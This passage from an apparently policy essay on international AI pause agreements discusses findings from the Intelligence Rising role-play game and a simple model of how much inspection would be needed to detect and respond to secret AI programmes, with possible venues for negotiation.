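In Gan's pause agreement, a country that discovers cheating can only restart its own programme or keep waiting, whereas people in a role-play can try other responses. In Intelligence Rising, conceived by Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

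The game usually has eight to twelve players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the available technologies. It doesn't know what the other teams have chosen and may keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. According to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, each turn represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years in about four hours.

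To identify patterns, three facilitators separately listed what they had learned, then grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth author, who had not run any games. The facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings are mostly shared recollections, not counts.

In most games, companies moved faster than governments could respond. Governments usually dealt with problems that had already appeared, and some that acted firmly on safety early on later turned to other goals. Theft of AI secrets was very common. Agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

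No team postponed deployment of the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Games went better when states cooperated or when players paused development before it reached artificial general intelligence. The facilitators came to think that an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy was critical, because a country that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack first.

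The game's designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind is partly an assumption, like Gan's 75 percent risk. The teams' refusal to postpone deployment is more informative because they chose it freely. But they also had victory conditions and knew the game would end that day, so they may have gambled more than real leaders would.

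The choice of players is another limitation. Of the 35 games whose location Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, 28 took place in the United Kingdom or the United States and none in China. Many players were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders. China's government tended to take safety seriously in the game, but this is mainly evidence of how the players imagined that government.

It is also hard to tell how many officials have played. Pre-existing groups, including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students, arranged 38 of the games. The list of groups has no category for governments, but three groups are marked "other". In 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring the game to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration.

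The games can still show modellers which actions their equations leave out. A country that discovers a rival's secret programme might attack it, steal its results or try to nationalise its own companies. Players often tried nationalisation or public-private partnerships late in the game, which supports the reader's question about Plan A. The games don't show how likely these actions are. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy computing power that Gan's game leaves out. A modeller could add an attack to Gan's list of responses and calculate whether the threat would deter cheating or make a crisis more dangerous.

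### What a shared model could add

Negotiators can use a shared model to find the source of a disagreement. Suppose one delegation thinks a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, and another thinks six. In Gan's example, deterring cheating would take 0.032 inspection findings a month if the first delegation is right and 0.064 if the second is. A proposal for 0.05 would therefore seem more than sufficient to the first delegation but dangerously low to the second. Using the model, they could trace their dispute to the catch-up time and then ask for evidence on how much followers copy.

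Delegations that test a proposal together can also discover that they should be asking a different question. Plan A lets companies in several countries reach the same level, so the time a follower needs to catch up matters less. Gan finds that an agreement between equally capable countries lasts only if a secret programme would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to win a decisive advantage. Negotiators would then have to discuss how large a lead is decisive, which Plan A's inspectors cannot determine by counting chips.

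A model can also estimate when cooperation would break down. In Gan's main example, cooperation is possible until month 18.9. If a five-year pause with the same conditions began in January 2035, cooperation would break down in July 2036, about three and a half years early. Plan A's conditions are different, so this isn't a forecast for it, but it does suggest that negotiators should schedule a review well before the end of the second year and decide in advance what would have to change for the pause to continue.

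### Objections and replies

Negotiators could use such a model without agreeing on how much danger it should assume, which critics can object is a matter of judgment. Each delegation could enter its own estimate and look for terms that are acceptable under both, just as the parties to the seabed talks could agree on payments without agreeing on future profits. This fails if one government thinks the danger is so small that it would gain almost nothing from a pause, a problem the model can reveal but not solve.

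Secret data are harder to deal with. Ebner and colleagues found that experts expected early cooperation to be most feasible on training and capacity-building, incident reporting and common definitions of risks, because these don't require countries to share sensitive details or access to compute. Incident reports could supply some of the missing data on how long companies and governments take to respond, but they would reveal little about the capabilities of a rival's unreleased models.

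Each side could also gain by misstating its inputs. In Gan's example, a government that wanted a shorter pause could move the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 12 by convincing the others that monitoring cost 25 percent more than it did. Outsiders can check some inputs, such as what inspectors and equipment cost, but not how much a government values strategic control. Negotiators would therefore do better to ask how far an input that can't be checked could change before the agreement failed than to argue about its true value.

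A precise figure can also harden positions. A minister who has told parliament that the country is safe until month 18 may find it hard to accept a review in month 12. Publishing ranges would help, and so would letting delegations run the model privately before they take a public position. But private runs make it easier for a delegation to search for the inputs that best support a position it already holds. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing on the range for each input before anyone sees the results.

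### Modelling only detection and response

Many of these objections lose force if the model covers only how long it takes to discover a secret programme and respond to it. Suppose negotiators want to limit the chance that a secret programme stays hidden for too long to q. Let C be the time a cheat needs to catch up, r the time from a finding to an effective response, and m the average number of findings a month. Then

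m = ln(1/q)/(C − r).

The table shows the findings required when q is 10 percent.

| Time from finding to response | Catch-up time of 12 months | Catch-up time of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 3 months | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 6 months | 0.38 | 1.15 |

*Average number of findings a month that inspectors would need to make while a secret programme is running.*

When the catch-up time is short, slow decisions greatly increase the monitoring needed. With eight months available, a government that takes six months to respond needs 2.5 times as much monitoring as one that takes three. Officials could estimate r through role-play, by giving a team a mock finding and timing its decision. They could estimate m by hiding an agreed number of chips and asking inspectors to find them. Both sides could watch these exercises, and neither would have to state a probability of catastrophe.

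The approach has limits. The catch-up time would still be disputed, though negotiators could plan for the shortest plausible value. A cheat might use the published results to avoid detection. A 10 percent chance of failure is an ambitious standard, since the countries in Gan's example would pay for only about 0.056 findings a month. They would accept even the lowest figure in the table only if monitoring became nearly four times cheaper or they valued cooperation more.

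### Possible venues

The US–China AI dialogue announced in September 2026 would be the most natural place to use a model of detection and response, because the two governments have most of the relevant information and would have to act on a finding. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, has proposed several goals for talks between them, including an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a definition of the kind of threat that would justify slowing down, and a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions. The red phone and the definition could shorten the time from a finding to a response, and the working group could measure that time in joint exercises.

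Future editions of the *International AI Safety Report* could help at an earlier stage by publishing a range for each disputed input and explaining which evidence supports each end. The UN climate panel's projections helped the builders of C-ROADS in a similar way. Ebner and colleagues already use the 2025 edition's division of risks into malicious use, reliability problems and wider effects on society.

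The UN scientific panel on AI draws on more countries than a two-country dialogue, so it might be a more trusted sponsor, but it would probably have more trouble obtaining secret data. It could ask modelling groups from several countries, including China and the United States, to run the same scenarios and explain why their results differ. Without a common exercise, governments may bring competing models to negotiations, as they did to the second round of seabed talks. They may also set up competing institutions. Semafor, citing CNBC, reported in 2026 that China was speeding up its plans for a global AI cooperation organisation.
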